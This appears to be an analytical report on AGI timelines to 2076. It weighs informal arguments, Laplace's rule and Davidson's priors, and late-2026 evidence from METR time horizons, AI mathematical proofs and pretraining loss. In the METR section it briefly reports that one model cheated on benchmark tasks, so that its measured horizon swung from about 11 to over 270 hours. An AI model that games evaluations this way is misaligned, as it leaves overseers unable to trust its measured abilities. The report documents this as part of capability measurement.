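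For this argument to support a date as late as 2076, funding has to continue even if today's methods stop improving, to pay for the search for better ones. That is fairly plausible, because a company that could sell an hour of skilled work for less than a worker's wage would have an enormous market, and investors do not care which method it uses. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who is sceptical that AGI is near, partly agrees. He says he would give a later date if he thought another long slump in AI funding were more likely, but that language models should already be able to earn a lot of money.

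Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, makes a version of this argument that is more directly about timing. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI requires, but researchers are more likely to reach that amount while they are quickly increasing how much they use. Shulman said that the computing power used for AI had been growing four times as fast as during most of the field's history. The chance of AGI in any given year should therefore be unusually high for as long as this growth lasts.

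The same reasoning makes the chance unusually low afterwards, and the growth can't last for fifty years, because spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028 and thinks it could slow progress more than he allows for. Suppose the boom gives AGI a 3% chance in each of the next ten years, after which investment stalls and the chance falls to 0.5% a year. The overall chance by 2076 is

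1 − (0.97¹⁰ × 0.995⁴⁰) ≈ 40%.

With these numbers, the chance of AGI by 2076 is below 50%, even though the boom is real and AGI is more likely to arrive in the next decade than in any later one. A boom is better evidence for AGI soon than for AGI in the 2060s.

In a January 2020 talk, Shlegeris suggested that building AGI may take machine learning about as good as it was then, plus many gifted people who decide at around eighteen to do machine learning research and go on to try to build AGI. He found this argument compelling, and said the number of eighteen-year-olds making that choice was "probably 10 times higher than it was 10 years ago". Using a base-rate formula that counted people instead of years, he was "feeling ~70% confident of AGI in the next 50 years".

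Suppose the number of gifted young people entering the field each year was flat for fifty years until 2010, then grew tenfold by 2020. Everyone who had ever entered would equal about nine years of recruits at the 2020 rate. If recruitment merely stayed at that rate, the next fifty years would bring in more than five times as many people as the field's whole history. If AGI requires a certain amount of talent, and we have no idea how much, it would be surprising if it required more than all these people could supply.

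The tenfold increase was Shlegeris's impression rather than a count, and he did not show how he got from it to 70%. More importantly, ten times as many people can test ten times as many variations on an idea, but they may not have ten times as many original ideas, especially if they all learned the subject from the same papers.

### No known barrier

Karnofsky bases his argument on an unsuccessful search for obstacles. He was deciding whether Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he helped to run, should fund work on AI risk. He asked about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such a change might not require AGI. Three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, helped him investigate. With three others, they listed kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not, and discussed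 how research might overcome each gap.

The list did not look especially long. None of the gaps clearly required a large number of breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or a better understanding of the brain. Karnofsky concluded that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat in the same period. For that goal, he could point to several difficult steps, some of which needed slow experiments and regulators' approval.

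Failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist only if the search would probably have found it. Karnofsky's team could list the gaps they knew of, but he thought it "highly possible" that there were many core problems they had not thought of. He also acknowledged that his three main advisers were close friends and not a representative group. He rejected the lazy version of his own argument, that a probability is fairly high because we can't prove it is low.

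By 2021 Karnofsky was more confident, and in *Forecasting transformative AI* he addresses a different objection, that AGI this century is such a wild idea that only extraordinary evidence could support it. He treats this as a question about the burden of proof. One reason to call the idea wild is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while AI that automated scientific research might make it grow by 100% a year or more. He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history, and that one extrapolation of the long trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Another report he cites found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. He admits that steady growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

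This argument shows that neither side starts with an overwhelming advantage, but not that AGI is likely, since a claim can carry no special burden of proof and still be false. Karnofsky's figures, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, imply roughly 57% by 2076, but he defends them with detailed calculations, not with this argument.

In an email posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky added that specific arguments for a date later than 2100 seemed "reasonably close to nonexistent". The post includes one exception, Robin Hanson's case that AI will take longer to develop than emulated brains. Sceptics might answer that they don't need a specific argument, because most ambitious technologies miss their expected dates for reasons nobody listed beforehand.

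### Missing insights

Benson-Tilsen does have a specific argument for a longer wait:

1. Building AGI means combining a number of deep ideas about intelligence, and we may not have all of them yet.
2. Few people ever produce ideas of this kind, and one idea often has to come before anyone can think of the next.
3. Extra money and staff therefore do little to speed up the search.
4. So AGI could be decades away, however large the boom.

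His examples of deep ideas include probability distributions, universal computation and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors.

How much this delays AGI depends on whether the ideas have to come in order. Suppose AGI needs ten more insights, each takes ten years on average, and a missing insight is as likely to be found in one year as in any other. If researchers can look for all ten at once, they have about a 93% chance of finding them within fifty years. If each insight depends on the one before, the chance is about 3%. When the insights have to come in order, the chance rises to 56% if only five are missing and to 88% if only three are. It is 54% if all ten are missing but each takes five years on average. Nobody knows how many insights are missing, how long each will take or whether they have to come in order, so the argument can produce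 almost any probability of AGI by 2076.

Benson-Tilsen disputes several common reasons for thinking that researchers already have the ideas needed for AGI. One is that they no longer see anything blocking the way. He replies that engineers who see no obstacle to building a bridge still have to design one that stands. Another is that AI lacks only one ingredient, such as memory or the ability to learn from playing against itself, and that researchers have already built a version of it. But a version that works for board games may have little of the power of the general ability. He also thinks that people misread language models. When a person speaks fluently about an area of mathematics, we rightly infer that they can apply its ideas to new cases, but a model that has learned from vast amounts of text may be fluent without that ability. He said he would expect AGI much sooner if a model produced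 new concepts as good as those of human scientists, and as often. The mathematical results of 2026 are directly relevant to that test.

One answer to the argument applies however many insights are missing. If AI systems can do AI research, they may find the insights faster than people would, even if the insights have to be found in order. Alexander thinks this could greatly shorten the wait or could stall for lack of computing power, and that nobody knows which.

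Benson-Tilsen makes one of the more careful informal cases against AGI arriving soon, but his own forecast implies that AGI by 2076 is about as likely as not. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years and a 40–45% chance in the forty-five years or so after that, with a median year of about 2075.

Many of the researchers Gates interviewed made vaguer versions of the same objection. Some said AGI would need a new paradigm, or that we would first have to understand fully how the brain works. Among the 22% who said AGI would never arrive, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. In early 2022 that was a reasonable basis for doubting that AGI was close, but a poor one for concluding that it would never arrive.

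### War, regulation and an agreed halt

Even if researchers could build AGI by 2076, something might stop them. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. His conclusion holds only if none of them occurs, and he says we cannot work out how likely they are from arguments about AI itself.

A student in Shlegeris's audience asked why he wasn't more worried that a nuclear war would delay AI research. Shlegeris thought such a war fairly unlikely because countries had already had nuclear weapons for decades without fighting one. When he ranked the events that might change the world before AGI did, he put biological disasters first, followed by stable dictatorships, a war between major powers and the emulation of human brains. He ranked climate change and volcanoes much lower.

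Some of the interviewed researchers expected people to notice the danger and stop. Gates doubted that humans would be good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it. Alexander gives a 15% chance that the United States and China would agree on a well-designed pause if the United States wanted one and opened negotiations.

A halt would also have to last a long time to affect the fifty-year claim. Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. If a worldwide halt began tomorrow, froze all progress for thirty years and then ended, his 75% would apply to 2075. A shorter halt would affect the claim for someone who expects AGI later. On Karnofsky's 2021 figures, a twenty-year halt would lower the chance by 2076 to about 43%. Regulation that only slowed research would cause a shorter delay than a halt,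 though a war could cause a longer one if it destroyed chip factories or the institutions that train researchers.

### Bodies and tacit knowledge

Other objections concern the nature of intelligence. Some of the researchers told Gates that AGI would need a body, and perhaps would have to grow up as a robot in surroundings like a human child's. If they are right, AGI depends on progress in robotics, even under a definition that leaves out physical work. Others said that humans have a special kind of creativity, or that it seems odd for a mind to make something smarter than itself. Gates answered that evolution, which isn't intelligent, made humans.

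The objection from tacit knowledge is that people know many things they cannot put into words. A nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before any measurement changes, and an editor may know that a chapter is in the wrong place without being able to say why. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued along these lines in 1972 against the AI of that time, which followed rules programmers wrote down. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's systems are networks of that sort, and they learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules.

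They do need the examples, though, and tacit skill often leaves few records. Millions of finished chapters exist, but hardly any accounts of what an experienced editor noticed while rearranging one. Alexander similarly suggests that improving may be harder for AI at the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from. The shortage of examples could keep AI out of some occupations for years after it had mastered others, which matters a good deal for definitions of AGI that include every task or every job. It is a weaker objection to AGI by 2076, because companies have fifty years to record experts at work or let AI systems learn on the job.

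### How many separate arguments are there?

Several of the arguments for AGI rest on the same observation, so the arguments as a whole make a weaker case than they may seem to.

| Argument | What it mainly rests on | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Brains are machines | Human intelligence exists and is physical | Possible, and probably eventually |
| Evolution did it | The same | Possible, and more weakly eventually |
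| People keep trying and advancing | The same, plus the record of AI research | Eventually |
| Money and computing power are growing | The success of deep learning | Sooner rather than later |
| Gifted people are joining | Largely the same success | By 2076, if talent is what limits progress |
| Nobody has found a barrier | Largely the same success | By 2076 is not far-fetched |

The first two rows are almost one argument. The last three are closely related because deep learning began to work unusually well in the early 2010s, which attracted investors and students and led experts to see fewer obstacles. If deep learning stopped improving, investors would become cautious, students would choose other subjects and experts would see more obstacles, all at about the same time.

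Counting one observation three times can make an unlikely event seem likely. Suppose a person starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2076, or odds of one to four, and decides that each of the last three arguments doubles the odds. If the arguments are independent, the odds become eight to four, or 67%. If all three restate the success of deep learning, the odds should double only once, to two to four, or 33%. The right answer lies between these figures, because money and talent partly reflect past success but also pay for and carry out the work that might produce the next one.

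The opposing arguments overlap less. A war, a shortage of insights and a lack of records of expert skill have different causes, so refuting one argument does little to weaken the others. A halt in funding is the exception, because it would become more likely if a shortage of important insights slowed progress.

### From "eventually" to "by 2076"

The argument that AGI will arrive by 2076, and not just eventually, depends on the claim that fifty years of work, at the pace we can expect, will be enough to finish what remains. This claim is fairly modest when expressed as a yearly chance. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, a chance of about 1.4% would make it as likely as not by the end of 2076.

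We know much more about the pace of the work than about how much of it remains. Money, computing power and talent are growing, so the next fifty years will probably contain far more research than the past seventy. But if the remaining problems are a hundred times harder than those already solved, five or ten times as much research may not be enough. People who argue informally estimate what remains in two ways. Shlegeris infers it from how much effort has failed so far. Karnofsky and Alexander list what AI still can't do and ask whether those problems look solvable. Alexander thinks AI is already smart enough for most knowledge work but is held back by confusion, a tendency to make things up, and a limited ability to act on its own and understand its situation. He sees all of these improving. Such lists are informative, but they leave out obstacles nobody has noticed yet.

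Impressions of how much is left to do also change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how expectations of AGI within a few years spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and faded later that year. Such swings make informal judgements about the next five years unreliable, but they matter less over fifty. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2029. Soroush Pour, who argued the other side on a podcast, gave the same chance by 2068, which is still within fifty years.

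The step is therefore plausible but far from secure. It would fail if several deep insights had to come one after another, or if the boom ended early and a long lull followed, and the informal arguments cannot rule out either. They can justify a probability near or somewhat above 50%, but they give no good reason to reject a careful estimate of 35%. Anyone who is 90% sure on these grounds alone has probably counted the success of deep learning as evidence more than once.

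## What does the length of the search so far tell us?

People have tried to build AGI for about seventy years without success. Laplace's rule of succession turns that record into a probability without anyone having to judge how much work remains. The rule gives AGI a 41% chance of arriving by 2076 if we count years of research, and it can give 90% or more if we count the people doing the research.

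### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, used the rule to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris explained it with an urn. Every year that people try to build AGI, God draws a ball from the urn and puts it back. A white ball means AGI and a black ball means another year without it, but nobody knows what proportion of the balls are white. The chance of a white ball in the next *m* years, after *n* black ones, follows in four steps:

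1. Call the proportion of white balls *p*, and assume at the start that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.
2. For any particular *p*, the chance of *n* black balls in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1).
3. By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* black balls in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. Dividing 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next *m* balls are all black, given that the first *n* were. The chance of at least one white ball is whatever remains, which is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

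Each black ball is evidence mainly against high values of *p*. Sixty black balls in a row would be almost impossible if half the balls were white, but unsurprising if one in two hundred were.

Shlegeris was speaking in January 2020 and counted sixty years of attempts. The chance of AGI in the next fifty years was therefore

50/(60 + 50 + 1) ≈ 45%,

which Shlegeris rounded to "around 40%". Most accounts date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed since then, so the chance by the end of 2076 is

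50/(70 + 50 + 1) ≈ 41%.

The rule always puts the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving about as far in the future as the start of the search is in the past. Calculated from 2026, that date is 2097, so by this rule AGI is somewhat less likely than not by 2076.

The starting date is open to dispute. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries several, including 1800, for the industrial revolution, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Starting in 1800 lowers the chance of AGI by 2076 to 18%, and 2000 raises it to 65%.

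### Years or people?

One of the students objected that a year is an arbitrary step, since God might as well draw a ball every second. Shlegeris answered that shorter steps make each draw less likely to succeed but allow more draws. The two effects almost cancel. If we count months, the chance by 2076 is 600/(840 + 600 + 1), or 41.6%, compared with 41.3% for years. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a formula for the limit as the steps shrink towards zero, which puts the chance at 41.7%.

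The choice of trial length matters more when trials are long compared with the record. In one of their examples, a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. The chance of one in the next ten years is 33% if a trial lasts a decade and 48% if it lasts a year. Seventy years of AI research is a long enough record that this isn't a concern.

Counting something other than time makes a much bigger difference. Shlegeris also suggested that God might draw a ball each time a researcher finishes a year of thinking about AI. Suppose the next fifty years bring *k* times as much research as all the years so far. Then *m* is *k* times *n*, the 1 in the formula is too small to matter, and the chance of AGI is

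*k*/(1 + *k*).

If effort over the next fifty years equals all past effort, the chance of AGI in that time is 50%. If it is ten times as much, the chance is 91%. In 2020 Shlegeris thought that, by this count, the chance would reach 50% within ten years, and he called the result "insane".

A tenfold increase is a reasonable assumption. Davidson's preferred source found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades. If the number of researchers has always grown at that rate, all the research done so far amounts to about ten years' work at today's pace. *k* would then be about 5 if growth stopped now, and about 10 if it stopped after seven more years.

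But a researcher-year is a doubtful unit, because using it assumes that each extra researcher adds as much to the chance of success as the last one did. In a field that grows by 11% a year, it also gives the strange result that the chance of success stays at about 10% every year, even after a thousand years of failure. Davidson rejects it for reasons like these and treats each 1% increase in the total research so far as one attempt, so that going from 100 researcher-years to 101 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. This fits the finding in economics that a field usually needs more and more researchers to keep advancing at a steady rate.

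The table applies Laplace's rule to all three units, assuming that research has grown by 11% a year since 1956.

| What counts as one attempt | Chance by 2076 if researcher numbers stop growing now | Chance by 2076 if they keep growing by 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 41% | 41% |
| A researcher-year | 84% | Over 99% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 20% | 42% |

Every row uses the same history and formula. This choice changes the answer more than any other choice in the calculation, including the starting date.

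### Demons and sunrises

Another student asked whether the same argument would work for anything. Shlegeris answered with the example of summoning demons. Five thousand years of failure lower the estimate, but the rule still gives about a 1% chance that a demon will appear by 2076, which is far too high. Shlegeris more or less conceded the point.

This is a case of the reference-class problem. To estimate how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened, we have to choose a class of similar events, and every event belongs to many classes with different records. AGI is a declared goal of a serious scientific field, as the atomic bomb was, but it is also a very old dream, like the philosopher's stone. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the online announcement of Davidson's work, argued that a prior suited to AGI should also suit similar technologies,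 such as mind reading, a cure for ageing and accurate forecasting ten years ahead. Anyone who finds the prior's results for those technologies absurd has a reason to distrust its result for AGI.

Davidson answers the demon objection by saying that the rule's inputs should differ from case to case. Demons have no research field, no growing budget and no working example comparable to the human brain. They are also much more likely to be impossible. This is a good reply, but it means that we need knowledge from outside the rule to distinguish AGI from demons.

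The uniform prior is the rule's other weak point. It treats a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* objects that many processes have rates in the lowest range, such as those that succeed only in rare circumstances. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that, even in Laplace's time, the hypotheses that the sun always rises and that it never rises deserved special weight, which a uniform prior doesn't give them. The rule therefore gives zero probability to AGI being impossible to build.

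The prior would also have been too optimistic in 1956. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. Updating on seventy years of failure removes most of that optimism, but not all. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

One student said that a person could get any answer they liked by choosing the prior carefully enough. Shlegeris had no theoretical reply, but had the impression that people who use the rule make fewer foolish forecasts than people who don't.

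### A more careful starting point

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces the 50% with a lower figure, the first-trial probability. This is the chance that a well-informed person in 1956 should have given to success in the first year. If it was 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next *m* years is

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *N* = 2, this is Laplace's rule. The formula uses Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Other settings he finds reasonable change the result much less than *N* does.

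Davidson looks at four reference classes to choose *N*. He finds one most informative: ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. A supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists scientific and technological successes. The atomic bomb, for example, took about 15 years from a time when nobody knew of the strong nuclear force, and the steam engine took almost 150 years from its first sale to supply most of America's power. The median time for his examples is 75 years. But he picked them because they had succeeded, so he lowers his cautious estimate by a factor of three to allow for the failures he left out.

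The last column of this table continues the formula to 2076, counting calendar years from 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance by 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 30% |
| The same, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 12% |
| The same, lower limit | 1/3000 | 2% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 23% |
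| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 20% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 17% |

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. The limit from past transformations, for example, rests on just two events. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the model, called the approach useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. That objection holds if we take the trials literally. A first-trial probability is easier to defend as shorthand for the chance of success over a longer period. For example, 1/300 amounts to a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, which people can at least have a view about.

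Davidson then combines three ways of counting attempts. On his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if he counts calendar years, 8% if he counts percentage increases in research, and 15% if he counts percentage increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. He starts with 30% of the weight on each method and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from the methods that had implied the highest chance of AGI by 2020. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8%, with 1% for cautious inputs throughout and 18% for aggressive ones.

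His report also goes beyond 2036. Its central estimate is 20% by 2100, and Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, quotes a figure of 13% by 2060. A straight line between them gives about 16% by 2076. These figures date from 2021, however, and Davidson's own correction for a failure up to 2025 implies that about 4 of the 16 points belonged to years that have now gone by. Without them, the chance by 2076 is

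(16% − 4%)/(100% − 4%) ≈ 12%,

the same as the calendar-year formula gives for 1/300. Even Davidson's aggressive inputs give only 35% by 2100. None of his three estimates comes near to making AGI likely by 2076.

### What the count leaves out

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He did not mean these figures as a final forecast, because that person would know nothing about what the machines could do.

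The omission can be serious. Suppose a crew has been digging a tunnel for seventy years. If that is all we know, Laplace's rule is a reasonable way to guess when they will finish. If we learn that they have dug nine of the ten kilometres, two of them this year, we should estimate from the rate of digging instead. Davidson accepts that his method is of little use where people can measure progress like this. In 2021 he thought it overstated the chance of AGI in the next few years because the best systems were still far from general, but it understates the chance if they are now close.

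*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* adds that the rule treats attempts as independent, although later attempts should have better odds as technology improves. Davidson tested a version of his model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. This version made success much less likely in the early decades, but after about fifty years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The model's assumptions allow that only one step might remain by then.

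The probability would be much lower if we knew that several steps remained. If two independent problems have each remained unsolved after seventy years of work, Laplace's rule gives a 41% chance of solving each by 2076, but only a 17% chance of solving both. With three such problems, the chance of solving all of them is 7%. This is another form of Benson-Tilsen's argument about missing insights, and it has the same weakness. The problems may also not be independent, in which case one discovery might solve them all.

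### What the rule is good for

Shlegeris defended Laplace's rule as a limit on how foolish a forecast can be, and gave the example of someone who puts the chance of a nuclear war with China within three years at 50%. After some 75 years with no nuclear exchange, the rule puts the chance of one in the next three years at about 4%. A person who says 50% needs to explain why these three years are so different from the others.

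The same test works on people who are sure that AGI won't arrive by 2076. They often point to the long record of failure, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who put the chance of AGI at 1/300 a year in 1956 should now put it at 1/370. To get the chance by 2076 below one in a thousand with Davidson's formula, they would have to start at about 1/50,000, which means expecting in 1956 that AGI would probably take some fifty thousand years. Anyone that pessimistic needs a reason other than the seventy years of failure.

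The record so far doesn't justify being sure that AGI will arrive by 2076 either. Counting years gives a 41% chance, or 65% if the count starts late. Only a count of researchers gives 90% or more, and that method would have made AGI look close at almost any time since the field began to grow. If such confidence is justified, the reason must be what AI systems can now do.

The rule is little help in choosing a probability between those extremes. Two people may agree about the whole history of the field, use Laplace's formula correctly, and still arrive at 40% and 90%, because they disagree about whether ten times as many researchers make ten times as much progress. They can't settle that disagreement by counting past failures.

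## How close does AI come in late 2026?

By November 2026, the best AI systems could complete about half of a set of software tasks that take human experts a working week, and AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI is still much worse at work whose results are hard to check, and robots lag behind software. These facts should affect a fifty-year estimate more than the number of past failures does, because they are more direct evidence of how much work remains.

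### METR's time horizon

METR measures the ability of AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on experts' estimates or the times of people who tested the tasks.
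2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, comes from the same curve.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon is also an average over very uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

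*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has a horizon of about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time at about six and a half months over the whole record, and a little over four months since 2023. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, which is three doublings short of a forty-hour working week.

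The figures for the newest models are rough. Cotra notes that one estimate of about 12 hours, for a model released in early 2026, had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had so few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR could give no reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

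Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive than it looks, but not the progress of 2026, all of which came above thirty minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of task length.

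### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

A week-long horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a week of an employee's job. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions, and a program can usually score the result. The people METR times are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, while an employee knows the project, the customers and what went wrong last time. Passing an automatic test is also a lower standard than satisfying a colleague. METR's *Notes* report its March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

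OpenAI and Google have published much lower figures from their own staff's use of AI. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They do well at monitoring training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures with horizons projected from benchmark scores. The times for OpenAI's and Google's internal tasks at 80% follow from the ratios Naam gives.

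| Tasks | Success rate | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 50% | About a working week |
| OpenAI's research tasks | 46% | Two to four hours |
| Benchmark tasks, best model on 1 September (Naam's projection) | 80% | 26.7 hours |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | 80% | About 12 minutes |
| Google's internal tasks | 80% | About 9 minutes |

Some of this difference comes from comparing different models. For comparable models, Naam finds that the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the remaining difference may come from tasks that were impossible as described, an objection Naam discusses. But a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

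If ordinary work simply trails the benchmarks, a factor of 33 is a delay of five doublings, or about eighteen months at METR's latest rate. That would hardly matter for a date in 2076. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. If so, we can't infer how fast AI is improving at ordinary work from how fast it is improving on benchmarks.

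### Proofs of famous problems

Among intellectual fields, AI has advanced most visibly in mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By 2025 AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In November a proof found with AI settled another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

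These successes were part of a wider pattern. djbinder's blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

Nobody had a solution to the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy, so these results refute the idea that AI can only repeat what people have already written. It is harder to say whether they meet Benson-Tilsen's test of producing new concepts as good as those of human scientists. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel concedes this and adds that progress has leaned towards narrow tasks such as finding counterexamples. djbinder's count does not support the point about counterexamples, since they made up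 a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's over the past decade.

Ord's point still stands, because a proof of an old conjecture answers a question somebody else asked. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the ability Ord finds missing, so that ability may be less necessary than people assumed. This is a fair inference about proving theorems, but a weaker one about jobs where much of the skill is deciding what to work on.

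Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof. Companies train models using reinforcement learning, which means letting a model make many attempts and strengthening whatever led to success. This works best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. By contrast, a head teacher who changes the timetable may wait two years for evidence of whether it helped, and the staff may still disagree about the result.

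### Pretraining loss

Pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, provides more general evidence. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI draw on the intelligence that pretraining creates, and publishes the loss of OpenAI's models as a measure of progress.

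OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The later rate is 7.1 times the earlier one, so the loss now falls by the same percentage in about seven weeks as it used to in a year.

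A commenter called gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the steep fall is temporary and reflects OpenAI catching up, partly by using computing power it already had. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the model it finished in about March 2026 combined two years of research. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

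Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. It does not affect the loss, as Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Two broader indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use a long output, such as extended reasoning, but this is only a hypothesis.

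The evidence for an earlier acceleration is broader. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability at about the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. The exception was a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly on the kinds of task companies train for.

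The loss figures are poor evidence that AI's capabilities are improving seven times faster, but better evidence that pretraining had not reached its limit. If gw is right, they also show that a company made little progress on a central problem for two years and then recovered within months.

### How much AI research does AI do?

After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that progress there had doubled in speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide range for this estimate, from 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

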